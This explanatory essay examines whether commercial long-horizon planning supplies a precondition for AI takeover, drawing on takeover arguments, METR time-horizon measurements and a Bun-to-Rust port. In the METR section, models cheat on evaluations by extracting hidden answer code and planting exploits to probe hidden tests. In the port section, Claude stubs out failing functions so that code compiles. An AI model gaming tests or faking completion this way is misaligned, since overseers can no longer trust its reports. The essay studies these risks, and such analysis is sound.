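# Long-horizon planning as a commercial requirement and a precondition for AI takeover

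## The argument and the terms it uses

Long-horizon planning is the ability to plan a task whose result depends on many linked steps, where early choices constrain later ones. Examples include building a bridge, running a drug trial and starting a company. AI developers want systems that can do such work from beginning to end with little supervision. Researchers who study catastrophic risk are interested in the same ability because an AI system that tried to take power from people would also face a long task of this kind, with people working against it throughout.

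Together these two observations suggest that ordinary commercial progress could supply part of what an AI system would need to take over. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Projects of high value need long-horizon planning.
2. Taking power, and keeping it against human opposition, needs long-horizon planning too.
3. The planning in both is one ability, which carries over from one domain to the other.

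Conclusion: developers who build AI systems that can plan valuable projects also supply a necessary part of what a takeover would need.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 only if premise 3 is also true. Violinists and surgeons both need fine control of their hands, for example, but if that control is specific to the instrument, learning the violin provides none of the control that surgery requires.

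The conclusion is also limited to what AI systems could do. It leaves open whether any system would want power or try to get it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, lists three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of AI: systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Planning is only one of the relevant capabilities, along with deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication. How much it matters that developers build planning into AI systems therefore depends on which of the other capabilities those systems have. If they had all the others, adding planning would remove the last capability barrier. Adding it would change little for now if they lacked most of the others.

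Much also depends on what "needs" means. If a takeover is impossible without long-horizon planning, withholding that ability would prevent one. If planning only makes a takeover easier, developers are still supplying something useful for one, but withholding it would not guarantee safety.

### What planning consists of

Planning here means choosing actions by using a model of the world to compare where different courses of action would lead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) illustrates this with examples such as a trip from New York to San Francisco, which is enough to show the five parts of planning.

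Suppose a woman in New York has a meeting in San Francisco at nine on Thursday morning. She has a model of the world, which includes a rough knowledge of distances, timetables and time zones. She generates options: fly on Wednesday evening, fly at dawn on Thursday, take the train, or drive. She evaluates them by predicting when each would get her there. The train and the car take days, and even the dawn flight lands too late, so she chooses the Wednesday evening flight. She breaks the goal into subgoals (buy the ticket, book a hotel, pack, get to the airport), and their order matters because the flight she books determines when she has to leave home. Then she monitors her progress and revises the plan. When the airline cancels her flight on Wednesday afternoon, she looks for a seat from another airport.

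Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built a planner with a similar division of labour, which they took from neuroscience and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. They gave each job to a separate instance of GPT-4, then a leading language model. One instance splits the goal into subgoals, another proposes actions, another predicts the state each action would produce, and another scores that state by estimating how many steps remain. Two more monitor the process, one by rejecting moves that break the rules and the other by deciding when the planner has reached a subgoal.

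In the full version, these instances carry out a search. The planner considers *B* possible actions from the present state, predicts the result of each, and repeats this from each result until it is *L* steps ahead. It then takes the first action on the path to the best-scoring end state. There are *B* to the power *L* end states, so ten options at each of six steps give a million. If the planner can find a good halfway point and search three steps to it and three steps beyond, it has two thousand end states to score. The reduction is greater for longer tasks, so choosing subgoals well is especially important for long-horizon planning.

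A system can have the abilities that planning requires without using them together. Mondal and colleagues note that GPT-4 would often try to move between unconnected rooms, although it could recognise the same move as invalid when asked about it separately. GPT-4 had the relevant piece of a world model but did not use it while planning. The researchers' planner, which divided up the jobs involved in planning, solved nearly seven times as many three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles (moving disks between pegs under strict rules) as GPT-4 did when answering directly. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the distinction still matters for premises 1 and 2, which are about these abilities working together.

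In Carlsmith's terms, a system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives and then carries those plans out. A language model that produces an excellent business plan because the prompt asked for one does not qualify unless it generates the plan in order to choose outputs that promote its objectives. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, while thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith is undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, because it carries out flexible strategies over long stretches of play but may do so without representing anything close to their long-term consequences. Acting successfully over a long period is therefore weak evidence of planning, so a separate term, planning-driven behaviour, is useful for behaviour that results from planning in a given case.

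His definition also covers systems that plan only some of the time, systems whose objectives are short-term, and systems made of several parts, none of which plans alone.

### Power and takeover

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever is useful in a given environment to many agents with different aims. Examples include money, computing hardware, infrastructure and social influence. A takeover occurs when AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes and people cannot regain it.

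"AI takeover" is a narrower term than "loss of control", which is more common in policy documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for any case where advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the phrase more broadly. It treats control as setting and achieving goals, so people can lose some of it to AI far below superhuman level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active from passive scenarios. In a passive scenario, people lose control by relying on AI for too many decisions, which can happen without any AI system planning it. Premise 2 covers only active scenarios, in which people resist.

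Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, draw a similar boundary. They study systems that seek power and resist correction because they consider these harder to recover from than systems that merely behave unpredictably. After rating 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, they call this kind of loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Planning is not listed separately among the eight properties they examine. The closest is agency, so their grade provides little direct evidence about premises 1 to 3.

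The systems that worry Carlsmith have two properties besides agentic planning. The first is advanced capability, which means the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power when done at a high level, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. He deliberately makes this requirement easy to meet, and says that some systems that meet it might not threaten anyone. The second is strategic awareness, which means the system plans with a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

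### One ability or many

A domain-general ability works on new subject matter without being learned again for it. A modular ability works on one kind of problem, and a system can have it or lack it independently of others. Most real abilities probably fall somewhere between. (Carlsmith and Mondal and colleagues use "modular" for something else, a system assembled from separate components. A planner can be modular in their sense and still plan in every domain.)

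Some of the five parts of planning may transfer between domains better than others. World models depend heavily on subject knowledge, and an engineer who knows how steel behaves under load may know nothing about how a parliament votes. Breaking up goals, comparing options and noticing that a plan has failed seem to transfer more easily. The most defensible version of premise 3 is therefore that these skills carry over and that the system can get the missing knowledge some other way. Language models have little difficulty getting that knowledge because, as Carlsmith points out, training on huge quantities of internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation.

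*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists long-horizon planning among the dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. It describes a model with this capability as one that can make plans with many interdependent steps, do so within and across many domains, adapt to obstacles and adversaries, and handle novel settings without much trial and error. This definition assumes premise 3, because a system that could plan only software projects would not count as a long-horizon planner. The paper's table does, however, list political strategy separately, and includes under it the planning an actor needs to gain influence. The definition at the start of this section does not require planning ability to be general, so that whether it is can be decided by evidence.

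### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition
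- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for military force, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for making money to spend on the takeover

Bostrom's list of superpowers has separate entries for strategizing and economic productivity. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded what the rest of civilisation could do together. He expected AI systems to have very uneven skills, though a system strong in AI research might use that strength to build the skills it lacked. Commercial ability helps a takeover by funding it, but nothing in the list implies that a system good at business would therefore be good at strategy.

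Carlsmith brought the two closer together by treating planning as part of both the danger from AI and the demand for it. His argument for existential risk has six steps. He first put the chance that all six hold by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to above 10 per cent. The first step describes systems with the three properties above, and the second is that people will have strong incentives to build them, mainly because planning and strategic awareness are so useful for work that people want done. He wrote that he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if such systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want AI to do.

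Three years later, in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made "long-term planning agents" a category for regulators. They argued that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that testing would probably fail to reveal this incentive in the most capable ones. They proposed barring developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type. Their argument goes beyond the three premises because it also concerns what planning agents would have reason to do, not only what they could do.

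### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would be in doubt if most of the value in the economy came from work that people can commission and check in short pieces. Barak and Edelman expect something like this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the period of GPT-3. They say software developers, engineers and artists have short-term goals because each produces something that others can judge on its own merits, whereas nobody can judge a leader's strategy with confidence until it has played out. They expect the vast majority of AI's power to come from short-term systems. But their distinction concerns how soon someone can judge the result, while premise 1 concerns how many linked choices go into producing it. A client may be able to test software in an afternoon even if a team spent a year making dependent decisions to build it. The premise would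 also fail if AI systems could finish long projects without planning, by learned habit or by trying things until something worked. This is a serious possibility, and Carlsmith himself says that inferring what AI will need for a task from how humans do it has a "quite poor" record.

The most direct evidence against premise 2 would be a realistic route to power made of short, opportunistic moves, each worth making by itself, or one that relied on speed or numbers alone. Barak and Edelman instead argue that the world is chaotic and that past some horizon even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so very elaborate strategies bring diminishing returns. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, similarly objected to Bostrom that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. If these objections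 are right, a takeover would still require planning, but planning would give an AI system little advantage over people helped by capable short-term AI. The conclusion would then be true but much less alarming.

The strongest evidence against Premise 3 would be people or AI systems that plan very well in one domain and badly in another, despite knowing enough about both. Barak and Edelman think human leadership already fits this pattern. They see very limited evidence that a talent for leading is as measurable or transferable as a talent for chess, and they point to leaders who succeeded in one setting and then failed in another that seemed similar. For AI, a good test would be to train a system on long software projects and see whether it also gets better at negotiation or political campaigning. Finding that newer models are better in all these domains would not show that planning skill transfers,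 because developers may have trained them on each one, or larger models may simply improve at everything.

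## What makes a task long, and how long a task AI systems can complete

People who write about AI use the word "horizon" for at least four quantities:

- human working time, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for the task
- the number of dependent steps, meaning choices that someone has to make in order because each one constrains the next
- the delay before feedback, which is how long it takes to find out whether a choice was a good one
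- span of concern, which is how far into the future outcomes still matter to the agent that is choosing

A task can be long by one of these measures and short by another. A chess game, the translation of a long book and a ten-year drug programme have quite different profiles:

| | Chess game | Translation of a long book | Ten-year drug programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | A few hours | Several months | Ten years for a large staff |
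| Dependent steps | About 40 moves a side | Few | Many |
| Delay before feedback | Seconds for the reply, hours for the result | Minutes, if a colleague reads the page | Months to years |
| Span of concern the work calls for | Until the game ends | Until delivery | A decade or more, for whoever directs it |

A translator who does 2,500 words a day needs 80 working days to translate a 200,000-word book. Ten translators could finish it in about eight days once they had agreed on the names, tone and recurring terms, because the wording of chapter 12 depends very little on the wording of chapter 3. A chess game takes only an afternoon, but helpers couldn't play its forty moves in parallel, because a player can't choose the twentieth move until the opponent has answered the nineteenth.

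Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, so a long chain of dependent steps does not by itself put a task beyond a machine. A chess program has a perfect world model (the rules of the game) and can try millions of continuations before choosing a move. A drug company has nothing comparable, so if it picks the wrong dose in an early trial, it may find out only when a later trial fails, after several years and many decisions that relied on that dose.

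Span of concern describes the agent, whereas the other measures describe the task. A translator can do good work without caring what happens after delivery. So can a chemist in the drug programme, provided that somebody above her cares about the result ten years out and sets her targets accordingly. (Span of concern matters most for the question of power, because resources that take years to gather are worth little to an agent that cares only about today.)

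A long-horizon task is one with many linked steps, so the drug programme easily qualifies and the translation barely does, despite the months it takes. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. It measures tasks in human working time but applies a similar rule, excluding work that people could trivially split up. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

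### How errors accumulate

Long chains of dependent steps are hard partly because errors multiply. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and every step has to be right, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*:

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
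| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

If a model makes a tenth as many errors per step, it can complete tasks about ten times as long. A rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent per step has this effect, but would look like almost no progress on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and conclude that short-task benchmarks can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

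The same reasoning works with time in place of steps. Suppose a system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes in human working time. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, since setting *t* equal to *h* gives one half. To find the 80% horizon, set 2^(−*t*/*h*) equal to 0.8, which gives *t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32*h*. The 99% horizon is only about a seventieth of *h*. On this model, a system that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would need tasks of under nine minutes to be 99 per cent reliable.

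The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) and found that it fitted METR's early results fairly well. He took the fit as a hint that longer tasks contain more subtasks and that failing any one of them means failing the whole task. In the same data, people's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant failure rate would predict, and Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes. He left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of task.

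The assumption of a constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, rather badly. On METR's original set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon should therefore have been about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Opus 4.5 failed 20% of tasks of that length, compared with the roughly 6% expected at a constant failure rate.

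Opus 4.5 was worse at short tasks and better at long ones than the model predicted. With an 80 per cent chance of success on each of ten 27-minute tasks, it would complete all ten only about 11 per cent of the time. Yet it completed about half of the single tasks that were roughly as long as those ten combined. A five-hour task in METR's suite is evidently not much like ten half-hour tasks done in a row.

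One possible reason is that the model corrects some of its mistakes during a long task. Another is that tasks of equal length vary widely in how well they suit a given model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Averaging over such a mixture produces the pattern seen in Opus 4.5. The success rate drops early because the model fails unsuitable tasks even when they are short, then declines slowly because it still completes suitable ones as they get longer.

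Some of the gap may also be noise. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 289-minute figure. If the true value were 110 minutes, the constant-rate model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27.

The GPT-5 result suggests that unevenness is a large part of the explanation, though this is only one model, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily. If so, a model that has failed a task will often fail again when rerun on it. A long project that involves many kinds of work would also be more likely to include something the model is bad at than a METR task of the same length, which usually involves only one kind.

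### Carrying out a plan and repairing mistakes

A system can also fail a long task despite having a perfect plan. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the prompt named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The prompt supplied all the steps, so the task needed execution coherence but hardly any planning.

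Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even where the small ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, so *p* was not constant. Long inputs caused only part of this decline. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on the next turn, which suggests that errors lead to further errors. Making the models larger did not remove this effect, but training them to reason at length before answering largely did. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, executed more than a thousand steps in a single turn.

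These results limit what we can infer about planning from a model's time horizon. The horizon could double because the model forms better plans, or because it makes fewer mistakes while carrying out plans it could already form. Only the first would be an advance in planning, though both would help with a business project or a takeover.

A system can also complete longer tasks if it repairs its errors. If it makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent, and the number of steps it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used error correction on a much longer task, a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and completed it without a wrong move. The system gave each move to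 fresh instances of a small language model, with a prompt containing the current position and the strategy for finding the next move. It collected answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes, and discarded any answer whose length or format suggested faulty reasoning.

The benefits of voting compound too. Suppose each instance is right 99 per cent of the time, all the wrong answers agree with one another, and the system accepts an answer once it leads by four votes. A wrong answer then wins about once in a hundred million moves, and the system has roughly a 99 per cent chance of completing the whole puzzle, compared with effectively zero without voting.

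This calculation assumes that the instances err independently. If they share a false belief, they will all vote for it. The puzzle also has a correct next move that anyone can work out from the current position, which is not true of most decisions in a drug programme. Asking a hundred instances which dose to test would reveal what the model believes, but the company would still have to wait for the trial. Delayed feedback therefore limits error correction, because a system can fix a mistake with little rework only if it discovers the mistake before building much on it.

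### How METR measures time horizons

METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times its own staff took when checking the task.

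METR then combines the AI model with a harness and runs it six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which fixes the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon, whereas a logistic curve can be steep or shallow. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 on the original suite was shallow. Fitted through METR's two figures, it gives about a 40% chance of success on a task twice as long as the 50% horizon, compared with 25% under the constant-rate model.

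In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. The table gives METR's estimates on the new suite for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Lee (2026), who took it from METR's page in April.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
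|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | METR added it in May 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for the suite to measure reliably |

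The human times are a weak point, with known biases in both directions. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long experts need, because its contractors have much less context for each task than someone who does similar work in their own job. It suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. But leaving out failed human attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for those failures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

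### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates are mostly shorter, and they depend on where the trend line starts and which tasks the suite contains:

| Models in the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (with original-suite estimates for models before 2023) |
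| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the task suite made the trend since 2023 steeper because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the faster growth reflects the choice of tasks.

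Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a slower estimate in August 2025. He estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically. He had thought there were reasonable arguments that expanding reinforcement learning would produce a much larger jump, to tasks of perhaps eight hours by that point. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but that jump did not happen.

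These differences greatly affect extrapolation. Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. The 131-day estimate seems the safest guide to recent years. METR gives it a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, but gives none for the 89-day estimate, which uses fewer models and depends more on those with the least certain horizons. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10 per cent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. An error that grows with task length would change it. This could have happened if, for example, METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

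### The ceiling of the task suite

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has enough tasks on both sides of it, including some that the model fails. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. Tasks were already scarce at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had 14 tasks. With so few, success or failure at one or two can visibly change the result.

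This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that the model can do very long software tasks, but a poor guide to how much better it is than Opus 4.6.

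As models become able to do more of the tasks in the suite, horizon estimates depend more on the details of the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that keeps a curve from following sparse data too closely. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less. The January figures in the table of horizons predate the correction. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 per cent cut equals about a month of progress, so the correction makes little difference overall.

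Cheating is a more serious difficulty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An evaluator can count such runs as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out, and each choice gives a different horizon. Counting them as failures may understate the ability of a model that could have done the work without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out shrinks an already small sample. METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating, so we can't have much confidence in any single number for GPT-5.6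 Sol.

METR has since turned to other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments. METR published updated measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical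 arguments.

Those results matter for planning because an agent cannot compare courses of action well if it misjudges how good their outcomes would be. In most software tasks, a test can do part of that evaluation, but a research manager has no such test when choosing which direction to pursue.

### From 16 hours to a month or a year

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Starting from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the number of doublings needed to reach each is:

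- for a month, log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings
- for a year, log₂(2,000/16), or about 7.0 doublings

These would take about 10 and 20 months at 89 days per doubling, and about 22 and 45 months at 196 days. This arithmetic assumes that the trend continues and that a year-long task differs from a 16-hour one only in length, so it is not a forecast.

The second assumption is especially doubtful. A person can finish a 16-hour programming task alone from written instructions, but work that lasts a year usually involves other people, and its goals tend to change along the way. It is unclear what a suite of self-contained, year-long tasks would consist of, or who would spend a year on each to establish how long it takes a human.

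A customer may also want a success rate above 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview off METR's chart as 4 hours. Reaching a working month from there would take about 5.4 doublings, and a working year about 9.0. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

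### What the measure leaves out

The time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time a system can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent might finish in a few hours a task that would take a person 16. Another agent could run for a week on thousands of short, separate jobs and still have a horizon of minutes.

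METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. According to METR's own paper, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, automatic scoring leaves less room for the open-ended tasks and value judgments found in ordinary work. The paper lists other differences too: none of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake.

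Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will replace many workers or threaten people's lives. The rise in horizons from a few minutes to many hours, on tasks that skilled programmers find demanding, is a large change in what AI systems can do with a computer. But METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and Naam puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google. The trend is evidence that AI systems are improving at long tasks, but any single horizon is weaker evidence of how long a job they can take on.

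The lack of opponents and the leniency towards mistakes in METR's tasks are particularly important for takeover. An agent debugging a program can try something, see it fail and try again without anyone trying to stop it. People who discovered an attempt to seize power would respond, so a failed first try could make the second much harder. A 16-hour horizon on METR's suite doesn't account for that response.

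The measure also does not capture span of concern. A system could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, or 16 weeks, without caring about anything that happens after the task ends.

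## How much planning engineering, research and business work requires

Carlsmith gives the main argument for premise 1, that high-value projects need long-horizon planning. He thinks planning is most useful in complex, unfamiliar settings that offer few chances for trial and error. For example, a company can't find a sound bridge design by building many bridges and seeing which ones stand, so its engineers have to use a model to work out the consequences of a design before they build it.

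He argues that much of what people want from AI has this structure, including selling profitable products, running scientific experiments and pursuing political or military goals. So do many of the smaller tasks within these, such as deciding what information to gather or how to divide a budget. The argument applies even to systems that only give advice, since a forecasting system may do better if it plans which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow.

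His warning against inferring what AI will need from how humans work also applies to this argument. He writes that it was unclear in 2021 whether the AI systems that wrote complex code planned at all, though one might have expected the task to need high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with little of a human driver's broad understanding. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, which looks like planning but may not be.

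A project can also need a long plan without needing an AI system to make it. The plan might come from the model, the harness or the people in charge, and only the first two sources would give AI systems the ability that premise 1 is about.

### How organisations carry long plans

Human organisations finish projects that last decades, although most of their staff focus on the current week's work. They do this partly through work breakdown, in which managers divide a project into pieces small enough for one person or team. Managers then identify the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest date the project can finish. Engineers at DuPont and Remington Rand developed the critical path method in the late 1950s.

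Suppose a couple want to open a bakery:

| Task | Weeks | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| A. Get the lease and permits | 6 | at once |
| B. Order the oven and wait for delivery | 10 | at once |
| C. Refit the shop | 5 | A |
| D. Install the oven | 1 | B and C |
| E. Hire and train bakers | 4 | at once |
| F. Trial baking | 2 | D and E |

The chain A–C–D–F takes 14 weeks, B–D–F takes 13 and E–F takes 6. The bakery can therefore open in 14 weeks, although the tasks add up to 28. The oven can arrive a week late and hiring can start eight weeks late without delaying the opening. A builder who refits the shop in two weeks instead of five would bring the opening forward by only one week, because the couple would then be waiting for the oven.

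Once the couple have this table, nobody else needs to understand it. The builder needs only a drawing and a start date, and the bakers don't need to know about the permits. Software can find the critical path. The hard part is making the table, because someone has to know that ovens take ten weeks to arrive, notice that the choice of oven affects the wiring, and redo the dates when the permit is late.

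Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who studied the Glacier Metal Company in London in the 1950s, thought that organisations assign long tasks to their staff in a regular pattern. He ranked jobs by their "time-span of discretion", the target completion time of the longest task that the job holder carries out on their own judgement. This might be a few weeks for a machine operator, two years for a department head, and more than twenty years for the chief executive of a very large corporation. He also reported that people whose jobs had the same time-span tended to name similar figures for fair pay, whatever their occupation.

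If Jaques was right, most jobs contain no task longer than about a year, and a small number of well-paid people make the long plans. Critics doubted that the measure was reliable, because deciding which task is the longest takes judgement and two interviewers can reach different answers about the same job. The evidence on pay came largely from interviews by Jaques and his colleagues, and other researchers who looked for the same pattern had mixed results. Critics also objected that length is a poor guide to difficulty, since a surgeon's hardest task may take an afternoon.

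The difficulty of identifying a job's longest task matters especially for premise 1. A scientist's job could count as a five-year programme or as thirty experiments of two months each, depending on whether she or her director decides what to try next. A job's time-span depends partly on how the organisation divides its work, and the organisation could divide that work differently for AI.

### Engineering: the Bun port

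*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner as the one engineer in charge. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computing cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner is not a neutral witness, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he now works there, but his account is unusually detailed about who did what.

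Sumner made the two largest decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, because he had found in an earlier port that this works better. He also chose to keep the Rust code as close to the Zig original as possible and leave improvements for later. He then spent about three hours talking to Claude about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Further instances of Claude went through the code to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires and Zig does not. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

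After that, the harness did most of the organising. It ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 instances of Claude at a time. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Compiler errors and failing tests determined what to do next. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the instances. Later the instances worked through failing test files, whose number fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

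The job was therefore much more like translating a long book than running a drug programme. It took a huge amount of labour, but people could translate each file mostly independently of the others once they were all following the same guide.

Claude did some planning itself. It wrote the workflows at Sumner's request, and when parts of the code turned out to have circular dependencies, it worked out where each part should go and moved it. But Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows for problems, and he found some that the instances had not dealt with. Early on, instances that shared a copy of the code kept undoing one another's work. Later, when he asked for every package to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. Both times, he had the instructions changed and the work continued.

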